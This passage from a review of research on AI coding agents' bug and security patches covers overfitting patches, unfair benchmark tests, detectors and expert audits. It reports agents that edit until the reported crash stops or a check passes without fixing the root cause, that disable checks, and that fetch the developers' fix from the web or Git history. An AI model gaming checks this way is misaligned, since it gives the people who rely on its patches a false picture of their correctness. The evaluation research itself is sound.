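One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for symbolic maths. SymPy rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but when a user switched off automatic evaluation, it rejected ordinary points too. This happened because, with evaluation off, the function that extracts the imaginary part of a number always returned something that Python treats as true. The developers changed the check to test whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error, but SymPy now accepted imaginary coordinates as well. PatchDiff exposed the fault with a test that tries to create such a point. GenProg's libtiff patches had made much the same mistake by disabling a check that fired wrongly.

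Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand to see where the differences came from. In 36 cases, the model's patch and the developers' patch changed the same behaviour in slightly different ways. In 21, the model changed something that the developers had not, such as the handling of a special input. In only four, the model left out something that the developers had changed. The other 16 pairs had no changes in common.

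They then judged whether each of the 77 patches was correct, and found 22 that were certainly wrong:

- Eleven resolved the issue but broke something else, like the SymPy patch.
- Six fixed the issue for only some inputs.
- Three included an unrelated change that did harm. One Django patch fixed the bug but also repeated a line of code, which put duplicate entries in a list.
- Two contained plain coding errors, such as a reference to an exception type that the code had never defined.

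So side effects account for at least 14 of the 22. Half of the 22 had passed every developer test.

Of the remaining 55 patches, Wang, Pradel and Liu judged four correct and could not decide about 51. They estimate that 11% of all 877 patches were certainly wrong, assuming that their sample was typical. If all the undecided patches were wrong too, the figure would be about 31%. Neither figure includes faults that both the developer tests and PatchDiff missed. The agents are fairly old. They resolved 53% to 62% of the tasks, while the best models had reached about 81% by early 2026. The newer models' wrong patches may be of a different kind.

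### Tests that reject valid fixes

Tests can also reject correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description.

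In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the developers' implementation. For example, the tests for one task in Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions this name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests start. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description didn't mention. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the model was given the description of only one.

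The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks, but unfair tests are most likely among the tasks that models fail.

Passing an unfair test can be a sign that the model has seen the answer before. One Django task requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of Django had introduced this parameter. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including OpenAI, could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the issue for some tasks. Comparing a patch with the developers' fix is less informative if the model is partly working from memory.

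OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. Some of the tests reject valid fixes, and others let incomplete ones through. Human reviewers picked weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while AI agents did so in 4.1%. This was their largest disagreement, and it suggests that AI reviewers are worse at noticing what a test fails to check.

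*I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) describes a similar problem in CVE-Bench, an independent benchmark of 20 real vulnerabilities in Python projects. Many of the maintainers' fixes came without tests, so the author had a language model write tests from the security advisory, the old code and the fix. Each test had to fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. This procedure can't show whether a test would also accept a different valid fix, and five of the tests turned out to reject valid fixes. After the author corrected them in May 2026, each model's solve rate rose by 3 to 7 percentage points, or roughly two to four of its 60 runs. The models' ranking didn't change.

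Tests are most likely to be too narrow when someone writes them with a particular fix in mind. A repair loop that uses a project's older tests should have less of this problem. But when a loop does reject a correct patch, it keeps trying until another patch passes, and that patch may be wrong.

### Tools that try to spot overfitting patches

PatchDiff needs the developers' fix for comparison, which doesn't exist yet when a repair tool is working on a new bug. Researchers have therefore built detectors meant to recognise overfitting patches without a reference. Static detectors look for suspicious patterns in the code, dynamic ones run the patched program on extra tests, and learned ones use a model to classify the patch. *ComPass*, for example, describes a learned detector that correctly classified 88% of 2,274 patches.

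In *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques*, Williams, Avraam and colleagues (2026) tested six other detectors under more realistic conditions. Earlier studies had often pooled patches from many tools that ran for different lengths of time, and some had added human-written patches to get more correct examples. Williams and colleagues used only sets of patches from tools run under the same conditions, and kept the tools' original mix of correct and incorrect patches. One set contained 819 patches from ten older tools, and 16% of those patches were correct. The other contained 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a repair tool based on a language model, and 37% of those were correct.

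ComPass's precision depends on the share of correct patches in the set it checks. Its reported precision is 87.5%, which means that 87.5% of the patches it approves are correct. Its published figures imply that about half the patches in its test set were correct and that it approved about 12% of the wrong ones. If it kept the same error rates on a set in which only 16% of patches were correct, its precision would be about 58%. Williams and colleagues didn't test ComPass, so its precision on their data could be higher or lower.

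One of the six detectors crashed on about half of the older tools' patches, so most comparisons cover the other five. The table gives results for the dynamic detector Invalidator and the learned detector LLM4PatchCorrect.

| Detector | Source of patches | Correct patches approved | Overfitting patches approved | Approved patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older tools | 100% | 100% | 16% |
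| Invalidator | Older tools | 92% | 65% | 21% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | Older tools | 45% | 13% | 40% |
| None | RepairLLaMA | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Invalidator | RepairLLaMA | 89% | 88% | 38% |
| LLM4PatchCorrect | RepairLLaMA | 37% | 23% | 49% |

Invalidator approves nearly all of RepairLLaMA's patches, so it adds almost no information there, and it takes more than five minutes per patch. LLM4PatchCorrect raises the share of correct patches among those it keeps, but it rejects more than half of the correct ones. A static detector based on how natural the code looks rejected 49% of the older tools' overfitting patches but only 23% of RepairLLaMA's, perhaps because language models write natural-looking code even when it is wrong.

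Williams and colleagues also tested whether a detector saves a developer any work compared with reading the plausible patches in random order. For random reading, they calculated how many patches a developer would have to read for a 95% chance of seeing a correct one. If a bug has four plausible patches and two are correct, reading two gives an 83% chance and reading three makes it certain, so the developer would have to read three. For a detector, they counted the overfitting patches it approved plus one. On the 45 bugs for which the older tools had produced a correct patch, random reading did at least as well as the detector on 71% to 96% of the bugs, depending on the detector.

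This comparison is somewhat unfair to the detectors because it assumes that a developer reads every bad patch a detector approved before reaching a good one. For one bug with 8 correct and 21 overfitting patches, Invalidator approved all 21 overfitting patches and so scored 22, while random reading scored 8. A developer who read Invalidator's approved patches in random order would probably have done about as well as random reading. For 16 of the 45 bugs, every patch was correct, so no detector could beat random reading. Without those bugs, the range is 55% to 93%.

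Other results don't depend on this scoring. LLM4PatchCorrect discarded every correct patch for 21 of the 45 bugs, and the other learned detector did so for 29. On RepairLLaMA's patches, none of the five detectors was clearly better than guessing on a measure that requires recognising both correct and overfitting patches. Detectors also have little work to save, since a developer who reads patches at random typically has to look at only two or three per bug.

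### When a different fix is also right

Most of these studies treat the developers' fix as the standard, but a patch can differ from it and still be right. Wang, Pradel and Liu could not decide whether 51 of their 77 patches were correct, because the issues lacked enough detail. One issue in Matplotlib, a plotting library, was about an error when saving a figure in Python's own storage format. Python couldn't store an attribute called the canvas. CodeStory's patch leaves the canvas out, so the canvas is empty when the user loads the figure again, but the developers' fix keeps it available. The issue contains only a request to fix the error, with no indication of whether the canvas should be available after loading. The project's maintainers could perhaps have settled such cases, but the researchers relied on the issue, the code and the tests.

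The developers' fix isn't always right either. CVE-Bench reports that some of the maintainers' security fixes were insufficient. PatchDiff compares fixes only by testing functions that the project's own tests already call directly, so it can miss side effects in parts of the program those tests never reach.

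## Security patches tested with more attacks and output comparison

PatchDiff needed a language model to write each test. For memory faults in C and C++, researchers can compare programs on far more inputs because a fuzzer generates the inputs, a sanitizer detects misuse of memory, and a program with a trusted fix supplies the expected output. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined all three to check patches from 11 repair agents for 213 vulnerabilities in 32 open-source projects. On average, the agents stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but produced a patch that passed every check in only 45.3%.

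### Patches that stop only the reported crash

Earlier benchmarks often graded a security patch on little more than whether it stopped the original proof of concept (PoC). *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counted a patch as a success if the program compiled and the sanitizer no longer reported the vulnerability on that PoC. The best agent tested fixed 34.0% of the vulnerabilities. By 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex passed 97.3% of the benchmark's 300 tasks when Shen and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

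They found that 81% of Codex's patches changed a function on the crash stack, which is often the right place for a fix. But in 92 of the tasks, the developers had fixed code elsewhere, and 64% of Codex's patches for those tasks still changed a function on the stack and passed.

A bug in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language, shows how such a patch can be wrong.

### A compiler fault patched in the virtual machine

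mruby's compiler translates a program into bytecode, and its virtual machine (VM) runs the bytecode. When a method call has up to 14 arguments, the compiler puts each one in its own register. When there are 15 or more, it packs them into an array and puts the array in a single register. The VM counts the arguments to work out which arrangement to expect.

Some assignments add two arguments to the ones the programmer listed: a keyword argument and the value to assign. With 13 listed arguments the total is 15, so the compiler should pack them. But its check used 14 where it needed 13, which led to the crash in three steps:

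1. The compiler leaves the 15 arguments in separate registers.
2. The VM counts 15 arguments and expects an array.
3. The VM treats the first argument as a pointer to an array and reads memory it shouldn't.

The sanitizer detects only the last step. The public record of the bug, OSV's *CVE-2022-1276* (2022), also describes it as an out-of-bounds read in `mrb_get_args`, the VM function that reads arguments. The developers fixed the bug in a compiler file, *codegen.c*, and their commit message gives the two extra arguments as the reason.

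An agent instead made the VM check that the first value is an array. This stops the reported crash, but the compiler still produces the wrong bytecode. The VM has several routines for reading arguments, and the agent added the check to only one, so a similar assignment to part of an array still causes an out-of-bounds read. Replaying more attacks could expose this remaining bug.

The other problem arises when the first argument happens to be an array. The new check then succeeds, and the VM unpacks that array as if it held the whole argument list. Given an array containing 1 and 2, for instance, the method would receive 1 and 2 in place of its 15 arguments, and the program would continue with the wrong values. More attacks would not expose this, because nothing crashes and the sanitizer reports nothing. The unpatched program treats such a call in the same way, so comparing the old and new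 programs would find no difference. Comparing the new program with the correctly patched one would reveal the error.

### Choosing the bugs

PatchBench contains only vulnerabilities like this one, where the fixed code is not on the call stack at the crash. Shen and colleagues started from ARVO, a collection of reproducible crashes found by OSS-Fuzz. For each bug, they ran the PoC and recorded the call stack twice, first when the program reached the code that the developers later fixed, and again when it crashed. They kept a bug if the crash stack contained none of the fixed functions and the two stacks shared at most half of the functions that appeared in either. For example, if the first stack has four functions, the second has six and they share three, the overlap is 3/7, which is within the limit.

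Such bugs are common but not the majority. In *RootSink*, Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2026) split developers' fixes into blocks of changed lines and looked for a single block that stopped the crash on its own. Of the 1,162 crash-stopping blocks that they could place in a function, 413 (36%) were in functions that weren't on the crash stack. Agents would therefore probably do better on an ordinary mix of crashes than on PatchBench.

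The ARVO fixes also needed checking. For one bug in Skia, a graphics library, the commit that ARVO listed as the fix only changed how the fuzzing program interpreted its input. The PoC no longer triggered the overflow, but the overflow was still there. Shen and colleagues inspected the fix for every task by hand, discarded tasks like this one, and removed unrelated changes from the remaining fixes, which became PatchBench's reference patches.

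### Memorised patches

As with SWE-bench, the models may have seen the developers' fixes in training. To look for signs of this, Shen and colleagues built a similarity score called DiffBLEU, which ignores comments and the wording of messages. It gives 60% of the weight to matching code in the added and removed lines, and 40% to the structure and data flow of the code around them. Shen and colleagues set the threshold for "memorised" at 0.75 using 100 patches labelled by three security researchers. On another 100 patches, the researchers judged every patch above the threshold to be a close match to the developers' fix, but only 1.1% of those below it.

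On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of the patches from three agents scored above the threshold, ranging from 22% to 28% depending on the agent. The average was 11% when the same models had only the vulnerable code and no tools.

The 25% is better evidence that the patches resemble the developers' fixes than that the models remembered them. A missing bounds check often has one natural fix, and an agent that can explore the project and test its work may reach that fix more often than a model working from a code fragment. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't inspect the training data. Agents can also look up a fix they don't remember. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes one agent that downloaded the developers' fix from the web and another that copied the pattern of an earlier fix from the project's Git history.

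PatchBench blocks web access and also changes the code, so an agent that remembers the old patch can't simply paste it in. For each bug, Shen and colleagues reversed the developers' fix and searched for the newest version of the project in which this still caused the same crash. They then rewrote the code around the fault without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into a new function.

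On these tasks, at most 1.4% of any agent's patches scored above the threshold. This doesn't prove that memory explains the 25% on SEC-bench, because PatchBench's bugs are also harder to locate. About 40% of the patches scored zero, meaning they changed none of the places that the reference patch changed.

### How PatchBench checks a patch

PatchBench generates test inputs by fuzzing the vulnerable program in two ten-minute stages. In the first, a directed fuzzer starts from the PoC and produces inputs that follow the same path through the program up to some branch, then diverge. These include related attacks and harmless inputs that run much of the same code. In the second, a conventional fuzzer explores the program more widely. The first stage found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per vulnerability, and the second found 4.

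PatchBench then runs every input on two programs, the vulnerable one and the one with the reference patch. An input counts as an attack if it triggers the reported crash in the vulnerable program but not in the reference-patched one. It counts as benign if neither program produces a sanitizer error. An agent's patch must pass four checks:

1. The patched program runs every attack, including the original PoC, without a sanitizer error. It may process the input or reject it.
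2. It runs every benign input without a sanitizer error.
3. Its output on the benign inputs matches that of the reference-patched program.
4. It passes every unit test that the reference-patched program passes.

Depending on the program, the output may be a decoded value, a parsed object or the contents of a file, and Shen and colleagues modified each project's fuzzing program to record it. Some programs give slightly different output each time they run. To avoid mistaking this for an error, the researchers built and ran the reference-patched program three times and discarded any input whose output varied.

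Fuzzed inputs can also be so malformed that the program rejects all of them, and comparing outputs then reveals very little. To avoid this, a script for RDKit, a chemistry library, wraps the fuzzer's raw bytes in a minimal valid molecule file.

### How the agents did

The 11 agents include Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and several versions of OpenHands, an open-source agent that works with different models. The others are Atlantis, Buttercup and RoboDuck, which took the top three places in the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), a US government competition for automated security repair.

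| Agent | Stopped the original crash | Withstood all attacks | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 71.8% | 47.9% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
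| Buttercup | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 65.3% | 38.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 48.8% | 31.5% |
| RoboDuck | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| **Average** | **83.1%** | **65.9%** | **45.3%** |

For Codex, the extra attacks lowered the success rate by 15.5 percentage points. The checks on normal behaviour lowered it by another 22.5 points by catching failures that more attacks alone would have missed.

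Replaying the PoC at the end showed very little about whether Codex's patches were correct. Codex failed 87 of the 213 tasks, but in 81 of those it had stopped the original crash. The agents could replay the PoC while they worked, so they could keep editing until the crash went away. The prompt also told them to fix the root cause, but that instruction evidently wasn't enough to prevent these failures.

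Le and colleagues saw a similar effect when they gave an agent the PoC's source code for 62 bugs in Go programs. The agent's patches stopped the crash for 95.2% of the bugs, up from 69.4%, but the share for which they also passed the tests the developers had added with their own fix rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

Grading on a single PoC can also put agents in the wrong order. OpenHands with GPT-5 came fourth on the original crash, 18 points ahead of OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. On the full set of checks it came eighth, four tasks behind the Gemini version, though that gap is too small to show that the Gemini version is better.

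Raising the spending limit barely helped. Shen and colleagues normally allowed $5 per task, or up to $20 for Atlantis because it runs four groups of agents at once. When they raised the limit to $25 for three agents, Codex improved from 59.2% to 61.5%, and the other two gained about as little. All 11 agents failed the same 67 tasks. One likely reason is that an agent whose patch already passes the PoC gets no signal that anything is wrong.

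Extra attacks also catch bad patches on a benchmark that, unlike PatchBench, isn't restricted to off-stack fixes. Wang and colleagues ran Codex with an older model, GPT-5.2, on 178 vulnerabilities and fuzzed for 12 hours per bug to find related attacks. Of the 174 patches that stopped the PoC and passed the project's tests, 21 (12%) failed on at least one of the new inputs. On PatchBench, 33 (16%) of the 207 Codex patches that stopped the original crash failed on the extra attacks.

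### What the output comparison adds

Few patches caused new memory errors on benign inputs. On average, 95.7% of results passed that check, while 79.9% passed the unit tests and 75.5% passed the output comparison.

Many patches that failed the output comparison also failed another check. When Shen and colleagues removed the comparison and kept the other checks, the average solve rate rose by 8.1 points, from 45.3% to about 53%. The increase ranged from 4.7 points for RoboDuck to 11.3 for OpenHands with GPT-5.

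Shen and colleagues inspected all 18 Codex patches that had failed only the output comparison, and none of them properly fixed the vulnerability. Without the comparison, all 18 would have been wrongly counted as successful fixes.

AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 vulnerabilities that Meta (2025) released, compares the internal state of two versions of a program, one with the agent's patch and one with the developers' patch. It finds a function that leads to both patches, pauses both versions there with a debugger, and compares the arguments, local variables and return values. It runs each input three times and ignores values that change between runs.

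The drawback of this method is that two correct programs can do the same job with different internal values. For example, two good patches might allocate buffers of different sizes but write the same file. A local variable that holds the buffer size would differ, and AutoPatchBench could reject one of the patches. PatchBench avoids this problem by comparing only the program's final output.

Meta's results include too few correct patches to show how often output comparison rejects a correct one. Security experts reviewed 44 patches that had survived ten minutes of fuzzing and judged only five correct. The comparison accepted all five, along with seven wrong patches, and rejected the other 32. A check that rejected 45% of correct patches would still accept all five about one time in twenty.

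The comparison removed most of the bad patches. The models, now old, stopped the crash for about 60% of the 113 simpler vulnerabilities in the benchmark, but produced a patch that passed both fuzzing and the comparison for only 5% to 11% of them.

### Four ways the patches fail

Shen and colleagues examined patches that stopped the original crash but failed a later check, and found four recurring patterns.

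The most common flaw is a local check that covers too little. It appears in 41 of Codex's 81 patches of this kind, and in a similar share of the patches from two other agents. In RDKit, Codex enlarged an array just before the point where the program had written past its end. Other attacks still crashed the program by sending the same bad values into different arrays.

In the second pattern, the agent makes the program safe but leaves its behaviour wrong, because it changes code downstream of the fault. Assimp, a library that loads 3D models, had a loop that skipped an invalid face without advancing a counter. Claude Code rewrote the loop with a new counter, which stopped the overflow, but the library then returned a different number of faces in a different layout.

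Some agents remove the code that crashes. This can be the right fix, such as when a program frees the same memory twice and the patch deletes the second call. But in nDPI, a library that identifies network traffic, Buttercup deleted the whole block that extracts information from encrypted connections. A decade earlier, GenProg's patches had often deleted code in the same way.

The fourth pattern, a check that rejects valid input, is less frequent. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from PHP. The function `range()` returns a list of values between two endpoints, but with certain combinations of types it treated a number as text and crashed. A repair tool added a check that raises an error unless both endpoints are text. PHP is supposed to accept mixed types, so `range(9.9, '0')` should return ten numbers from 9.9 down to 0.9,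 but with the patch it raises an error. The patch passed the PoC and all of PHP's existing tests, and only the test the developers added with their own fix exposed the problem.

PatchBench could miss a patch like this. According to the title of the developers' test, `range(9.9, '0')` itself crashed. PatchBench would class it as an attack, which a patch is allowed to reject. The output comparison covers only inputs that never crashed, so it doesn't show whether a valid input that used to crash now gives the right answer.

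The tests that developers write for their fixes often check this. Yu and colleagues collected 209 vulnerabilities with such tests and ran three repair tools on them. Of the 2,952 patches that passed the PoC and the existing tests, 42.3% failed the developers' new tests. Some of these failures may be false rejections, since tests in projects such as libxml2 compare the exact text of an error message. Newer models do better but still fail often. Le and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 112 bugs and found that it stopped the crash for 90.2% but passed the developers' new tests for only 60.7%.

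### Bad patches that pass every check

Shen and colleagues also reviewed the patches from Codex and Atlantis that had passed all of PatchBench's checks. They found that 7.1% of Codex's patches and 6.8% of Atlantis's fixed the root cause only partly. Counting those as failures would lower Codex's solve rate from 59.2% to about 55%.

These patches changed the program's state in ways that none of the test inputs exercised. Longer fuzzing might expose some of these changes, but it isn't guaranteed to reach every relevant path. Shen and colleagues suggest adding symbolic execution, which analyzes the code to work out what input would make the program follow a chosen path. A tool could then look for inputs that run both the code the agent changed and the code the developers changed.

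The developers' own tests miss a similar share of bad patches. Yu and colleagues read 1,702 patches that had passed those tests and judged 10% of them wrong because they bypassed a security or functional check. A repair loop that handles a new vulnerability would probably let through more bad patches than either benchmark, because it has neither a reference patch nor the tests that developers will later write.

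## Security patches judged by reviewers after passing every automatic check

Some patches passed PatchBench's checks even though they were incomplete, which Shen and colleagues discovered only by reading them. Reading patches is slow, but it can catch mistakes that no test input triggers. In two studies, experts read patches for vulnerabilities from the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), which Atlantis won. A third study, by the password-manager company 1Password, used language models for most of the grading, and critics dispute its results.

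### Expert review of patches from AIxCC

In the AIxCC final in August 2025, systems from seven teams spent about 143 hours finding and patching vulnerabilities in C and Java projects without human help. The organisers had written most of the 63 vulnerabilities themselves, taking ideas from old bugs, so that the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the competition and ran two simpler agents on the same 63 vulnerabilities for comparison. These were Claude Code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent that searches the code and writes a patch. Each agent got the PoC, the sanitizer report and the crash stack, and had three runs per vulnerability, with up to three patches per run. The researchers built every patched program, replayed the PoC and ran the functional tests. Two security experts then read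 the patches that passed.

The experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches wrong (38%), and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). That left Claude Code with correct patches for 33 of the 63 vulnerabilities and MultiRetrieval with correct patches for 31, about half in each case.

AI-generated patches look much more successful when a study relies on automatic checks alone. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and passed the project's functional tests. By that standard, Claude Code repaired 16 of 19 Java vulnerabilities from the competition (84%). In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code met much the same standard on 53 of 63 vulnerabilities (also 84%), but only 52% of the 63 had a correct patch.

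Several of the wrong patches changed behaviour that the functional tests didn't cover. One was for Commons Compress, a Java library that unpacks archives. An archive can contain symbolic links, files that point to another location, and an attacker could use one to reach files outside the destination folder. The patch only needed to check where each link led, but it rewrote relative links as absolute paths, which stop working if someone moves the folder. A patch for libavif, an image library, produced wrong colours at edges because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels that the colour conversion uses.

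Other patches dealt only with the symptom. When a program got stuck in an infinite loop, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of iterations without fixing the cause. A few patches added new bugs. One patch to systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, caused a memory leak by deleting a call that frees memory.

Claude Code's patches cost about $120 in model fees, while checking them took a week of one person's work.

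### Why some teams' patches were more reliable

The competition systems did more checking than Claude Code or MultiRetrieval, and most of them submitted a smaller share of wrong patches. The table shows five of the seven.

| System | Tested on several PoCs | Fuzzed the patched program | Had a model judge the patch | Patch accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artiphishell | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Atlantis | Yes | No | Yes | 83.8% |
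| Buttercup | Yes | No | No | 79.2% |
| RoboDuck | Yes | No | No | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | Yes | Yes | Only for patches without a PoC | 23.3% |

Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tested patches against several PoCs, fuzzed the code after patching, or had a model reflect on the work. Buttercup, for example, used a separate agent to analyse failed attempts and suggest corrections. But these checks can't fully explain the differences in accuracy, since FuzzingBrain used all three and was the least accurate.

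Submission strategy probably matters more for the two systems at the bottom. Most of their wrong patches came in bursts on one or two projects, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates. Both systems also submitted patches for suspected vulnerabilities they had no PoC for. The rules did little to discourage this, because a system that was right only half the time lost just 6% of its score on a project. RoboDuck still lost second place because of its inaccurate submissions, which included PoCs as well as patches.

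Artiphishell's 100% may reflect which patches it withheld more than how well it wrote them. It fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, had a model look for superficial fixes and side effects, and waited at least an hour before submitting so it could choose the patches that stopped the most PoCs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 100% to this strict filtering and to the particular vulnerabilities that Artiphishell patched. Artiphishell earned 54.3 points for patches, compared with 171.0 for Atlantis. Technical faults reduced its score, and the filtering may also have discarded some correct patches.

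Atlantis and Buttercup are probably better evidence of what extra checking achieves. Their error rates of 16% and 21% are about half of Claude Code's 38%, though the systems didn't all patch the same vulnerabilities. Together, the competition systems fixed 16 vulnerabilities that neither Claude Code nor MultiRetrieval fixed correctly.

Some patches fixed more than the reported crash. The network proxy shadowsocks had five buffer overflows in one large function, all with the same pattern. Three systems recognised the pattern and corrected every instance, including some for which they had no PoC, even though two of the three could write a patch only when they had a PoC to start from.

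### Ten agents on the same vulnerabilities

In February 2026, Team Atlanta, the group that built Atlantis, repeated the comparison with newer agents. *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* covers ten configurations, combining four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Copilot) with five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each configuration worked once on each of the 63 crashes, with up to three attempts, and received the error output whenever a check failed. The researchers reviewed all 630 patches by hand and cross-checked 456 of them. Several of the researchers had also worked on Zhang and colleagues' study, so the standards are probably similar, but the two reviews aren't fully independent.

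The best configurations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 vulnerabilities, and about 20% of their passing patches were wrong. The weakest correctly fixed about 36, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong. One can estimate how many patches passed from these rounded figures, assuming the same configurations were best or worst on both measures.

| Configuration | Patches that passed | Correct patches |
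|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | 53 | 33 |
| Weakest configuration, 2026 | about 60 | about 36 |
| Best configurations, 2026 | about 56 | about 45 |

On these estimates, the number of correct patches rose by about a third from 2025 to 2026, but the number that passed the automatic checks rose by only a few. A company that chose an agent by its pass rate might even pick the weakest one.

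The model mattered more than the agent. Replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 gave the clearest improvement, while changing the agent usually changed the result by only a few patches. Each configuration ran once, so differences that small could be due to chance.

In all, the reviewers found 145 wrong patches that had passed every check. Team Atlanta sorted them by type, and some belong to more than one type.

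| Type of mistake | Patches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed or broke functionality | 55 | Adds the right check for a null pointer, but also an early return that skips later processing |
| Treated the symptom | 38 | Resets a dangling pointer where the program crashed, not in the shared function that should have set it |
| Guard too weak or missing | 28 | Limits the size of a memory allocation, but still allows huge ones |
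| Wrong function or type | 15 | Relies on a length that the attacker controls (Wireshark) |
| Wrong security strategy | 15 | Restricts a dangerous feature that the program should switch off (Log4j2) |
| Disputed | 4 | Reasonable but imperfect, and the reviewers disagreed about whether it was correct |

The most common problem was changed functionality, which affected 38% of the wrong patches. On PatchBench, which contains only bugs whose cause is away from the crash site, the most common flaw was a check that covered too little. The mix of mistakes therefore depends a good deal on which bugs the researchers choose.

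Agents made mistakes in Wireshark and Log4j2 because they lacked knowledge about the software, and these mistakes are hard to spot from a crash report. Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic, has a function that returns the length a packet claims to have. An attacker can set this length to any number, so the program must not use it to size a memory operation, but many agents' patches still did. Log4j2, a Java logging library, can look up objects through JNDI, a Java service that can also fetch them from other computers. Many agents restricted the lookups to certain protocols, but the correct fix was to disable them completely.

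The 145 wrong patches were all for 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities. If they had been spread at random, only about five vulnerabilities would have had none, but 29 had none. For some of those 29, few patches may have passed the automatic checks at all. Even so, agents seem to go wrong on the same vulnerabilities, so agreement between two of them is weaker evidence of a correct patch than it looks.

### Choosing among several agents' patches

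Team Atlanta then tested whether a model could pick the correct patch from several. They gave Copilot, running GPT-5.3 Codex, the passing patches from three to ten configurations. They told it that the patches had passed the tests but might still be wrong, and required it to choose one.

The researchers first looked at vulnerabilities for which at least one passing patch was wrong. For almost every group size, the model chose more correct patches than any single configuration had produced. With seven or eight candidates, it tied with the best configuration. Across all the vulnerabilities, the model's choices did at least as well as the best configuration in the group.

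Three patches gave the best results on average. One trial with eight did better by one patch, but cost rises in proportion to the number of agents.

Team Atlanta think comparing patches helps to identify the wrong ones. Next to a clean fix, a wrong patch may stand out because it has redundant checks, edits unrelated code or takes a roundabout route. This could explain why choosing between patches works here, while taking a majority of repeated judgements did little in Iyengar's maths data, where the judge saw only one answer at a time.

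The model had to choose a patch even when all the candidates were wrong. This limits the method because wrong patches cluster on the same vulnerabilities. A natural extension would be to let the model reject every candidate, but Team Atlanta did not test that.

### The FLAWED study

The AIxCC vulnerabilities cover many projects and types of bug, but the organisers didn't set out to make them especially hard to fix. In August 2026, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet reported on six other vulnerabilities that are especially hard to fix, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (F.L.A.W.E.D stands for "Fix-Like Artifacts With Embedded Defects"). The vulnerabilities were in the Linux kernel (the Copy Fail bug), Chrome, the mail server Exim, the message broker ActiveMQ, the Java framework Spring AI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each official fix changed several files, functions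 or code paths. All six vulnerabilities became public between March and May 2026, so the models were unlikely to have seen the fixes in training.

The researchers tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in three ways: a single attempt, repeated attempts with help from a validator, and free exploration. For each vulnerability, they used nine prompts with different instructions and information, some of it deliberately wrong. They requested 20 patches for each combination, for a total of 6,480 attempts, and left out 400 in which the model appeared to look for the official fix. Both models then graded every remaining patch, and the results are averages of the two grades.

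1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), which the company revised in October, gives these results for the other 6,080 patches:

- 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without harmful changes to the program's behaviour.
- 20.1% fixed it but also changed unrelated behaviour, for example by rejecting valid input.
- 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or both.

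The share of clean fixes was 31% when the prompt contained only correct information about the vulnerability and the fix, but 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the direction of the fix.

More than a third of the patches in the first two groups were also fragile, meaning they blocked the path to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In Spring AI, for example, user input could reach an expression evaluator that can run arbitrary code. Both models often escaped certain characters in the input, but a different malicious input might get past the escaping. The correct fix was to replace the evaluator with a restricted one.

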